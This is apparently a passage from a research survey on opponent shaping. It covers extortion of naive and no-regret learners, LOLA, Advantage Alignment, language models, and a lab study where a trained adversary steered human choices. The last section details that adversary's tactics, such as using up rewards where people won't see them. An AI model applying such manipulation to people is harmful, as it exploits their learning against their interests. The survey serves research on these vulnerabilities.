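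The experiments in the 2025 version all use the same small model in two-player, two-move games. The models can't talk to each other, so they can't make promises, threats or offers, any of which might strengthen shaping or help the other side resist it. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, and tested each shaper on the opponent it had trained with, whereas Khan and colleagues tested theirs on newly initialized learners. An agent that meets a stranger in the real world may have had no chance to train against it, so the results for language models are better evidence that such shaping is possible than that it would be easy.

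### How the shaped learner fares

The shaped learner did worse in some games and better in others than it would have against another naive learner, and sometimes the same method produced both results. A second useful comparison is with the payoff the learner could have guaranteed itself. A follower that truly best-responds never gets less than this, however clever the leader is. The extorted player gets −1.57, which is above its guarantee of −2, and the language model that gives way in Chicken gets almost exactly its guarantee of 1.

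The learners that fell below their guarantee lost more than being led would explain. They fell below it because they had not finished learning, or had learned a habit that the shaper then exploited. This happened to the naive learner that M-FOS kept from settling on a strategy, to Shaper's opponent in the finite prisoner's dilemma, and to the language models in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies.

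The learners gained only in games where the shaper benefited from their cooperation and could not do better by exploiting it. Sometimes the game itself ensured this, as in the stag hunt. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma and the version of M-FOS trained on average reward, the researchers ensured it by changing what the shaper was rewarded for.

A learner could detect the worst of these losses without knowing anything about shaping. The language model that averaged 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma could have done so by comparing its average with the 1 it could get by always defecting. The extorted player and the driver who gives way would find nothing wrong by this test, since each is already doing the best it can against the policy it faces. To do better, they would have to accept a loss for a while and hope that the other side changes its policy. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation,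 none of the naive or LOLA learners that M-FOS faced punished it in this way. A naive learner has no reason to, since it treats the other's policy as fixed.

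## Exploiting learners that carry a no-regret guarantee

The worst losses in the shaping experiments would have shown up in a simple check, in which the learner compares its average payoff with what one fixed action would have earned. No-regret learners make this check part of how they learn. If the other player's moves over T rounds are a₁, …, a_T and the learner's moves are b₁, …, b_T, the learner's regret is

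Regret = [max over b of Σ V₂(aₜ, b)] − Σ V₂(aₜ, bₜ)

The bracket is the total that the best single action would have earned, and the last sum is what the learner earned. A learner is no-regret if, whatever the other player does, its regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

One standard method, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have earned high payoffs, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the method's average regret over n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

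The no-regret guarantee looks like strong protection because it holds even if the other player picks every move to hurt the learner. In the long run, a no-regret learner gets at least as much as it could have guaranteed itself. In matching pennies, for example, at least one of the two fixed moves always breaks even or better in hindsight. The language model that averaged −0.99 therefore had a regret of at least 0.99 a round, and a no-regret learner would have ended up close to 0 or above it.

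However, the comparison holds the other player's moves fixed, even if they would have changed had the learner behaved differently. Suppose a learner and a tit-for-tat player both cooperate for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the learner earns a total of −100. Constant defection against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 0, so the learner's regret is 100. But tit-for-tat would have responded to constant defection by defecting, and the learner would have earned −198.

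Defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating against either move, so the regret relative to constant defection equals the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated. A no-regret learner therefore has to stop cooperating, even with a partner who would reward it. An extortioner cannot exploit such a learner, but tit-for-tat cannot teach it to cooperate either, and it ends up with about −2 a round. (This applies to learners that choose single moves. A learner that chose a whole policy for each episode could count the reactions within that episode.)

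### Leading a no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how a player, whom they call the optimizer, should act when it knows that the other player is a no-regret learner. They prove that an optimizer with Stackelberg value V can, for any ε > 0, earn at least (V − ε)T over T rounds, minus an amount that becomes negligible per round as T grows. The optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs, but not which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

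An example from their paper shows how this works. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the payoff of 2 in the bottom right corner, but a learner that expects Bottom plays Middle. If the optimizer plays Top with probability p, Right is a best response only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.91. In this range, the optimizer averages 2 − 4p against Right, which is at most 0. The optimizer gets 0 when the learner plays Left and −2 when the learner plays Middle, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

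The optimizer can reach that value by committing to play Top half the time. But the learner then does equally well with Middle and Right, and a no-regret guarantee doesn't restrict which of two equally good actions it chooses. If it chooses Middle, the optimizer loses 2 a round. Deng and colleagues solve this by mixing in a little of another strategy that makes the desired reply strictly better than the rest. For example, if the optimizer plays Top 51% of the time, Right earns the learner at least 0.02 a round more than any other reply. Once the learner's average regret is down to 0.001, it can have given a different reply in at most 5% of rounds. This adjustment lowers the optimizer's payoff by 0.04 a round when the learner plays Right.

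The proof assumes that no action of the learner's is matched or beaten everywhere by a mixture of its other actions, since no adjustment could make such an action strictly best. (In this particular game the optimizer can also get 0 by always playing Top, to which Left is the only best reply.)

A no-regret learner can thus be led like any other follower. In the duopoly, a no-regret firm whose rival makes 60 units every round will learn to make 30. It has no regret despite its lower profit, because 30 is the best reply to 60.

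### Switching halfway through

The optimizer can earn more than it would as a Stackelberg leader against many common algorithms. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another action's. Multiplicative weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

Suppose the game above lasts 1000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest running total. The last three columns show what each action would have earned the learner by the end of each phase.

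| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 551–1000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 a round in a game where no fixed commitment could earn more than 0. A real mean-based algorithm randomizes and switches more gradually, but the result is similar. In the proof, the small payoff of 0.1 shrinks as the game gets longer, and the optimizer's average approaches 1.

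From round 501 onwards, Middle would have given the learner a payoff of 1 every round. The learner didn't choose it because 500 rounds of Top had pushed Middle's total far down, and that total only caught up at the end. The optimizer influences the learner only through this record of past payoffs. M-FOS exploited a similar lag in naive learners, but had to discover it through training.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, but would have earned 100 if the optimizer had played Top throughout. It still has no regret, because the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so checking regret alone would not reveal the shortfall.

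The optimizer's gain depends on timing. If the game continued past round 1000, Middle would take the lead, and the optimizer would lose 2 in every further round of Bottom. Finding the best plan is also hard in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within some fixed loss per round of the best sequence against a mean-based learner, even if the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs and exact update rule. This is a worst-case result about games that grow with the number of rounds, so small games like this one may still be easy to exploit.

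In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learner's regret limits how far the optimizer can exceed the Stackelberg value. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an optimizer can still collect a surplus over this value against a broad family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. The surplus grows at least as fast as the square root of T, the number of rounds, but its average per round shrinks to zero.

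### Learners with no swap regret

A stronger guarantee closes the gap. Swap regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by following a rule such as "whenever you played Right, play Middle instead", with a separate replacement allowed for each action:

Swap regret = [max over π of Σ V₂(aₜ, π(bₜ))] − Σ V₂(aₜ, bₜ)

where π(b) is the action that replaces b. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner 450, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is 0.

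If the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Across the rounds in which the learner played Right, the optimizer used each of its moves with some frequency, and no swap regret means that Right is a best response to those frequencies. A leader could have committed to the same frequencies, received Right in reply, and earned the same average, so that average cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to each of the learner's actions, and so to the game as a whole. Under the halfway switch, the learner has swap regret because the optimizer played Bottom in every round in which the learner played Right, and the best response to Bottom is Middle.

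Hartline explains that such a learner escapes the trap by keeping a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves from Left to Right, the record for Right is still empty, so one round of Bottom is enough to put Middle ahead. The learner defends itself only through how it uses its own past payoffs. It needs no model of the optimizer and does not try to influence it.

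Having no ordinary regret is enough to give a learner with only two actions this protection, because the gain from swapping both actions equals the sum of the gains from replacing each action with the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, an optimizer facing a no-regret learner that chooses single moves therefore earns at most about −2, whereas M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that a learner needs a no-swap-regret guarantee to hold an optimizer to its Stackelberg value. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value would give it over the whole game. They also show that when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as what an item is worth to it today, running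 a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible valuation may not protect it. A more demanding condition, polytope swap regret, is enough, but their method for meeting it takes time that grows with the number of possible plans (choices of an action for each valuation), which is 59,049 with 3 actions and 10 valuations.

The protection can also be slow to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer plays Up and earns 1 if the learner replies Left and 0 if it replies Right. The learner gets 0 from Left and, say, 0.01 from Right. Its best response is Right, so the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that still plays Left half the time has an average swap regret of only 0.005, while the optimizer averages 0.5. Such a small regret gives the learner little incentive to switch to Right quickly.

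Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if some optimizer playing against it can keep earning more than the optimizer's Stackelberg value. By this definition, a firm that lowers its rival's profit from 1600 to 900 by acting as the Stackelberg leader is not manipulating it, because the definition depends only on how much the optimizer gains, however much the learner loses.

### Several learners at once

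The guarantee of a Stackelberg value fails when the optimizer faces more than one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each get 1 if their moves match and 0 if they don't. The optimizer has only one action, and its payoff depends on what they do:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 |

Learners that adapt to each other can settle into a correlated pattern that is not a Nash equilibrium. In every Nash equilibrium between the two learners here, the optimizer averages 0. But the learners can also cycle through Top/Left, Bottom/Right and Bottom/Left forever without either having any regret, and the optimizer then averages −1/3. D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark, which is its payoff when the learners play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

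### What the optimizer has to know

All these strategies require the optimizer to know the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, ask whether the optimizer could learn them by playing. They construct two games with the same payoffs for the optimizer but different payoffs for the learner. For any method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A learner can make a limited number of mistakes and still satisfy the no-regret guarantee, and it can use those mistakes to hide its payoffs while the optimizer experiments.

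This protection is limited because the learner in the proof depends on the optimizer's method, so the theorem does not provide one algorithm that hides the learner's payoffs from every optimizer. Ordinary learning rules also reveal a lot about those payoffs. Suppose a learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that does better against the optimizer's last strategy. In Chicken, such a learner starts to give way once the optimizer goes straight more than 10% of the time. The optimizer can locate that threshold to within 0.1 percentage points in ten tries by testing 50%, then 25%, and so on, halving the interval each time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar method for learners whose update rule and step sizes the optimizer knows. The optimizer plays each of its actions many times and works out the learner's payoffs from how the learner's strategy changes. Once its estimate is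 good enough, it commits to a strategy with a safety margin, as in the 51% example.

The number of rounds an optimizer needs to find a nearly optimal commitment depends on the learner. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), it can take exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against learners with no swap regret. An optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against learners with no swap regret, but it can approach that value in fewer rounds than against those mean-based learners.

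In these results only one player plans ahead. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, instead let both players choose their algorithms strategically, and look for pairs of algorithms in which neither would gain by switching. If one player knows the game exactly, there is always such a pair that gives this player its Stackelberg value. In that pair, the informed player leads in every round and the other runs a no-swap-regret algorithm, which needs no knowledge of the game. Following is then reasonable because no other algorithm would earn the follower noticeably more against that leader.

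The less informed player has no such assurance, however small its disadvantage. In the paper's example, two games are equally likely, and the less informed player's own payoffs are the same in both, so it can't use them to tell which game it is in. To lead well, it would have to play C in one game and D in the other. The informed player wants it to play C in both, so the informed player always behaves as if they were in the game where C is right. The less informed player could act on information from an outside source, but here the information comes from an opponent who knows how the player would use it.

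When neither player knows the game exactly, better initial information does not determine which player can lead. In another example, the player with worse initial information can identify the game from its own payoff in the first round, while the other player learns nothing from its payoffs.

### Followers that look ahead

A follower can shape an optimizer that is still learning about it. A buyer who knows that a seller is adjusting prices may refuse a price worth paying so that the seller concludes demand is low. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies such followers, who give up some payoff now to mislead the leader.

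Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the price is 0.6. Refusing once costs the buyer 0.2. If the seller responds by cutting the price to 0.4 for all later rounds, the buyer gains an extra 0.2 in each. For a buyer who values each round 10% less than the one before, those gains are worth 1.8 today, which is more than the 0.2 lost by refusing.

The seller can remove this incentive by reacting more slowly. If it waits another 50 rounds before acting on a refusal, the same gains are worth only about 0.01 today, and the buyer does better by accepting the price. In general, if the follower discounts the future by a factor γ per round and the leader waits D rounds before using a response, the follower will never give up more than γᴰ/(1 − γ) in a single round to mislead the leader. For γ = 0.9 and D = 50, that is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The leader still has to use a learning method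 that tolerates errors of this size.

Like a learner with no swap regret, a leader that delays its reactions protects itself without trying to shape the other player. The delay slows its learning, although Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the slowdown in several settings by processing responses in batches. The method also relies on the follower being impatient. If the follower discounts each round by only 1%, the leader has to wait about 750 rounds for the same assurance.

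## Shaping agents that meet one another

A learner can also respond to shaping by shaping back. When both firms in the duopoly use LOLA, each earns less than if both were naive.

Neither firm can fix this alone. The table shows a firm's profit under each combination of learning rules. Each LOLA firm assumes that its rival's step size is 0.5.

| | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive firm | 1600 | 900 |
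| LOLA firm | 1800 | 1152 |

A firm earns more with LOLA whichever rule its rival uses, so owners who choose a learning rule for their firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Owners also have a reason to keep raising the step size their firms assume. A firm earns most by assuming 2/3 against a rival that assumes 0.5, and by assuming 3/4 against a rival that assumes 2/3. If both assume 3/4, each earns about 711. As the assumed step sizes approach 1, the price and both profits approach zero.

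In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) found the same dilemma in the tandem game. Two riders who use SOS, a variant of LOLA that stops shaping near a resting point, do better than two who use LOLA. But each rider does better with LOLA whichever method their partner uses, so Hutter expects competing owners to choose LOLA for their agents unless they can coordinate.

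### Agents that can predict each other

In Hutter's main experiments, two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, update their policies, and play again. They have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't play tit-for-tat. Each can predict how the other will act towards it and base its own move on that prediction. Since the other may be predicting too, this could lead to an endless chain of predictions. To prevent that, each agent must choose without predicting at least one time in a thousand.

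Four probabilities describe a policy: the chance that the agent makes a prediction, and its chances of cooperating when it makes no prediction, when it predicts cooperation, and when it predicts defection. Each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 40 and its partner gets nothing.

Hutter varied η, the step size that each LOLA agent assumes for the other, from 0.1 to 100. Both agents actually learned with a step size of 1. They defected at the lowest settings, as naive learners do. They almost always cooperated after 1000 updates when η was around 3. Higher settings made cooperation less reliable, though it remained the most common outcome.

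Predicting each other's moves was not enough for naive learners to sustain cooperation. Hutter started two of them close to a policy of mirroring the other's predicted move, and their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that nearly always mirrors, unconditional cooperation earns a slightly higher payoff than mirroring because it avoids accidental retaliation. Naive learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which gives their partners a reason to defect. A LOLA agent takes that effect into account and keeps mirroring.

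There was also no arms race like the one that ruins the duopoly. An agent with η = 3 earned no more on average than its partner with η = 1, and both earned close to 30.

The results were different in Chicken, where Hutter's payoffs were 30 each if both agents swerve, −30 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, 0 for that agent and 40 for the other. Two naive learners again ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, while LOLA agents competed to be the one going straight. An agent with η = 3 averaged 33.0 against a partner with η = 1, which got 9.8, and 39.4 against a partner with η = 10, which got 1.0. Two agents with η = 3 averaged about 21 each, only slightly above the naive learners' average of 20.

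As in the COLA experiments, when both agents used a large η and the first-order versions of LOLA or SOS, they could crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Each agent keeps expecting the other to swerve after its next update. SOS doesn't prevent this because it only keeps an agent's update from opposing the LookAhead direction, and an agent using LookAhead also expects the other to swerve.

### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

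In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that have each learned to exploit others can end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) show how this happens in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They call an agent learning-aware if it observes several episodes in a row and can therefore see how its partner learns. Such an agent learned to extort naive learners when trained against them, even if it started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

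The extortioner with a factor of 3 helps to explain this. Two such extortioners eventually settle into mutual defection, since each cooperates only after the other has, and then only five times in seven. But neither gives way as a naive learner would, and cooperating more always raises a player's payoff against this strategy, so each has an incentive to cooperate more.

Whether learning-aware agents cooperate with one another depends on who else is in the group. Meulemans and colleagues found that they came to cooperate when trained in groups that also contained naive agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents update only after a whole series of episodes, so they never see one another learn within a series and cannot discover that reciprocity would change a partner's behaviour. They can discover this by playing with naive learners. When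 naive learners are present, permanent defection by everyone is also no longer a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can do better by extorting them.

In the experiments with neural networks, learning-aware agents cooperated with each other but extorted naive learners in the same population. The learning-aware agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they were facing.

#### Why LOLA should not look too far ahead

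This account also explains why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy and takes one or more learning steps. After a few steps, the modeled learner still behaves much like the partner, so the agent is in effect playing against another extortioner. After many steps, the modeled learner has become compliant, and the agent's only remaining incentive is to extort it.

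Meulemans and colleagues tested this with a later version of LOLA, using 64 runs per setting. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked many steps ahead earned little. To find out why, the researchers trained a new naive learner against a policy that had been trained with 20 look-ahead steps. The policy extorted the learner into cooperating on unfair terms. The low scores therefore came from two agents trying to extort each other rather than from plain defection. Looking further ahead brings a LOLA agent closer to a Stackelberg leader but makes it a worse partner for another agent like itself.

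#### From formulas to sampled play

Those experiments used exact payoff formulas. For agents that learn from sampled play, Meulemans and colleagues developed a learning rule called COALA-PG. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of episodes played in parallel, so a single move affects the update only slightly, but that update affects all later episodes. COALA-PG credits the move for its effect on all of them. When the researchers trained the same networks with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting. They attribute this to M-FOS weighting the current episode too heavily relative to later ones.

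They also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, where two players gather apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each prefers the other to do the cleaning, and either can freeze the other for a while by "zapping" it. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the older methods, because there were more apples. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they zapped less and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with those methods.

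### Learning about a partner during play

In that account, naive learners create the incentive to extort, and learning-aware agents turn extortion into cooperation. The sequence models of Weis and colleagues can fill both roles. They adapt to a partner during an episode, which makes them open to extortion, and they can learn to extort through slower parameter updates. Neither process contains a built-in model of how the other agent learns.

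Each model played half of its training episodes against another learning model and half against a fixed player with five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. Weis and colleagues trained the models with either A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). In PPI, a model learns to predict whole games, simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible move, and shifts towards the moves that turn out better. Over 10 runs, both methods led the learning models to cooperate with each other.

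Weis and colleagues found that either of two changes led to mutual defection. The first was to remove the fixed players, which left the models no reason to learn to adapt to different partners. The second was to keep the fixed players but give each model its partner's probabilities at the start, or a signal that the partner was another learner. A model with this information doesn't have to work out its partner's habits during play, so it doesn't develop the adaptability that another agent could exploit.

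Whether transparency helps depends on what it reveals. Hutter's agents cooperated because each could predict how the other would respond to it, which made reciprocity possible in a single round. The signal in the experiments of Weis and colleagues, by contrast, identified a partner as a learner without revealing how it would respond.

Weis and colleagues also tested the mechanism one stage at a time. They trained a model only against fixed players, froze it, and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to extort the frozen one. When two models that had learned to extort in this way played each other, each got the other to cooperate more during an episode, and their parameter updates then reinforced this shift toward cooperation.

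The stages gave more mixed results with A2C. On a scale where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, the A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25 against its frozen opponent and the PPI extortioner about 0.9, so only the A2C extortioner did better than it would have under full cooperation. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, so the final stage is less certain for standard reinforcement learning than for PPI.

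### Advantage Alignment

Another approach changes a single term in an ordinary learning rule. Its forerunner, *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the other agent tends to choose actions with higher expected returns. A LOQA agent influences the other agent by changing the returns of those actions, so it doesn't need to simulate the other's parameter updates.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 against each other, close to the 0.35 of full cooperation, and −0.05 against an agent that always defects. They took two hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA.

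Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a product of advantages. An agent's advantage at time t, A₁(t), measures how much better its prospects are after the moves just made than they were on average beforehand. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ over k < t of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

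The bracket sums the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting less, so it measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. A₂(t) is the other agent's current advantage. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and β sets the strength of the shaping term, which affects the agent's current move as follows.

| Agent's past advantages | Other agent's advantage now | Shaping makes the move |
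|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely |
| Negative | Negative | More likely |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's past advantages sum to +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.27 · 2 · 2 = 0.08, so the agent learns to cooperate slightly more often in that situation. If they sum to −2, the modified advantage is −2.08, and the agent learns to cooperate less. The added term therefore rewards the agent for helping a partner that has treated it well and for harming one that has treated it badly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

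#### What the method assumes

Duque and colleagues assume that the other agent learns to maximize its own return, and that its probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's expected value to it. The shaping agent can then change the other's behaviour by making some of the other's actions more or less valuable. To do this, it has to estimate the other's advantages, which requires some knowledge of the other's rewards. When they tested the method in a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both sides' valuations public so that the method would not have an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

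"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" proves that LOLA's correction can also be written as a sum of products of advantages, under a technical condition on how parameters encode the policy. Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment does not push agents away from a Nash equilibrium, because every action the agents use there has an advantage of zero and the shaping term vanishes. This avoids the arrogance of the two LOLA firms, but agents already at permanent mutual defection would stay there, so the method has to steer agents away before they reach it.

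#### The Coin Game league and the shared orchard

Duque and colleagues tested fixed, fully trained policies against a league of others in the Coin Game, with 10 training runs of each learning method. Advantage Alignment agents performed about as well as LOQA agents. They cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and constant defectors could not exploit them. Extortioners, by contrast, would have exploited the agents that always cooperate.

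In the negotiation game, agents trained with ordinary PPO claimed as much as they could of every item. Agents trained to maximize the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted constant defectors. But training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues selected the best version of each agent from its training run.

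Commons Harvest is a larger test, in which seven agents share six apple bushes and each sees only its own surroundings as raw pixels. Picked apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so overharvesting destroys a bush for good. Duque and colleagues placed five copies of their Advantage Alignment agent alongside two exploiters. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an exploiter baseline gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and the next best method averaged 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of 10 training runs, so it doesn't show what a typical run achieves.

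What the agents learned depended on β, the strength of the shaping term. With β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded a bush, zapped intruders, and harvested with some restraint, a policy that earned the 1.63. With β = 2, most runs found a rotation in which agents left some apples on every bush. The rotation was the most prosocial policy, but the bush guards scored better when exploiters were present.

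### Climate investment and language models

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors face a century of climate risk. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing that risk, and investors decide which companies to fund.

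Before applying the method, they checked whether the simulation contained a conflict between private and collective interests. The default settings apparently produced none, since even very strong incentives to invest responsibly barely changed the outcome. In a simplified version, they proved that the conflict arises only when each dollar of mitigation removes a moderate amount of risk, so that mitigation pays for the group but not for the company that funds it. If each dollar removes too little risk, mitigation doesn't pay even for the group, and if it removes enough, selfish companies mitigate anyway. They created the conflict in the full simulation by multiplying the default effectiveness of mitigation by 70.

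In this modified version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, with or without incentives for responsible investment. They also spent less on mitigation to bring climate risk down to its floor of 0.48, because they invested when the risk was rising and shared the cost. Maximizing the sum of everyone's rewards failed once there were more than two companies and two investors, perhaps because it became harder to tell how much each agent's choices had contributed.

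The paper also suggests how Advantage Alignment avoids mutual defection. Early in training, an agent's estimates of its future rewards lag behind its improving policy, so its past advantages tend to look positive. The shaping term then favours actions that benefit the other agents, much as training on the sum of all agents' rewards would. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may already be cooperating.

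The result is weaker evidence about independent competing firms, which would have separate owners and no shared training process. In the experiment, training was centralized, all the companies shared one set of parameters, and all the investors shared another. Sharing parameters made training more stable for Advantage Alignment but hurt PPO, so the comparison used each method in its better form.

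Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train models meant to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), which adds opponent modelling to the training objective so that each update accounts for the model's influence on the other player as well as its own interest. Models trained this way by self-play on one cooperative and one competitive task improved at strategic reasoning, including on unfamiliar strategic tasks. But better strategic reasoning could help a model exploit a partner as well as cooperate with one, so this improvement alone does not show how the model's partners would fare.

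### When mutual shaping helps

The effect of two agents shaping each other depends largely on what each must do to make the other give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can encourage the other to cooperate by cooperating in return. This benefits the other agent, so two agents that both do it can both gain. In the duopoly, each firm induces the other to produce less by producing more itself, which lowers the other's profit. In Chicken, each driver induces the other to swerve by threatening a crash. When both agents shape in the duopoly or in Chicken, the harm from one agent's shaping adds to the harm from the other's.

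The available policies also matter, because an agent can offer a reward for cooperation only if its behaviour can depend on what the other does. A firm that chooses a single output cannot offer to cut back if its rival does. If the market repeats and both firms can react, they can restrict output together, at the buyers' expense. Hutter found a similar pattern when comparing two forms of Chicken. Both agents swerved more often, over a wide range of η, when the game repeated and they could respond to the previous round than when they could only predict each other in a single round.

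Reciprocity works less well when the agents prefer different equilibria, as the two drivers do. Accurate predictions do not remove that conflict, though they may prevent a crash.

Even in a suitable game, the agents have to learn that reciprocity increases their reward. The groups made up only of learning-aware agents defected, even though they were playing the prisoner's dilemma with policies capable of tit-for-tat. They lacked partners whose behaviour visibly changed in response to theirs.

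## People steered by a trained adversary in the laboratory

M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners by playing through their whole course of learning many times. People would not sit through that much training, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary against a model that imitates people and then tested the adversary on real people.

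They first fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. The network receives a person's last action, the reward it brought and what is now on the screen, and learns to predict the next action. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had proposed such networks in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) because the usual models of decision-making assume too much about how people learn and can fit their behaviour poorly.

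The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the fitted network ran during each session and received the person's actions and rewards as input. The adversary used the fitted network's internal state as a running summary of what that person had learned.

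The adversary therefore treats the way people learn as fixed and plans around how their choices will change. The table gives the number of people whose data trained the network, followed by the number who faced the adversary.

| Task | What the adversary sets | Constraint | People | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | Which options will pay on each trial | 25 rewards for each option in 100 trials | 484 / 157 | 50% of choices | 70% of choices went to the target |
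| Response inhibition | Order of the signals | 10% "no-go" signals in 350 trials | 770 / 139 | 9.5 errors with a random order | 11.7 errors |
| Trust game, own earnings | Share of money repaid | Five possible shares, 10 rounds | 232 / 209 | Random repayments | Adversary earned more |
| Trust game, equal earnings | Share of money repaid | Five possible shares, 10 rounds | 232 / 155 | Random repayments | Smaller gap between the players |

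### Rewards that people never see

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiley face whenever a choice earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It was trained to draw people to one square, the target, but had to assign both squares the same number of rewards. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task and launched a competition to find the best ways of influencing such choices.

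The 70% in the table is an average share of choices, so it doesn't mean that 70% of people gave way.

The adversary mainly exploited the fact that people saw only the result of the square they picked. It placed the non-target square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose that square, which used them up unseen. It typically began with several rewards in a row on the target, then placed them there less often once the person had settled on it, saving some for later. If the person tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded choices of the target more often.

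The adversary also exploited a habit of alternating. Someone who tries the other square and gets nothing tends to go back to the target on the next trial, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for that trial. Dezfouli and colleagues identified these tactics by running the adversary against the fitted network, where it steered 76.4% of choices to the target, somewhat more than it did with people.

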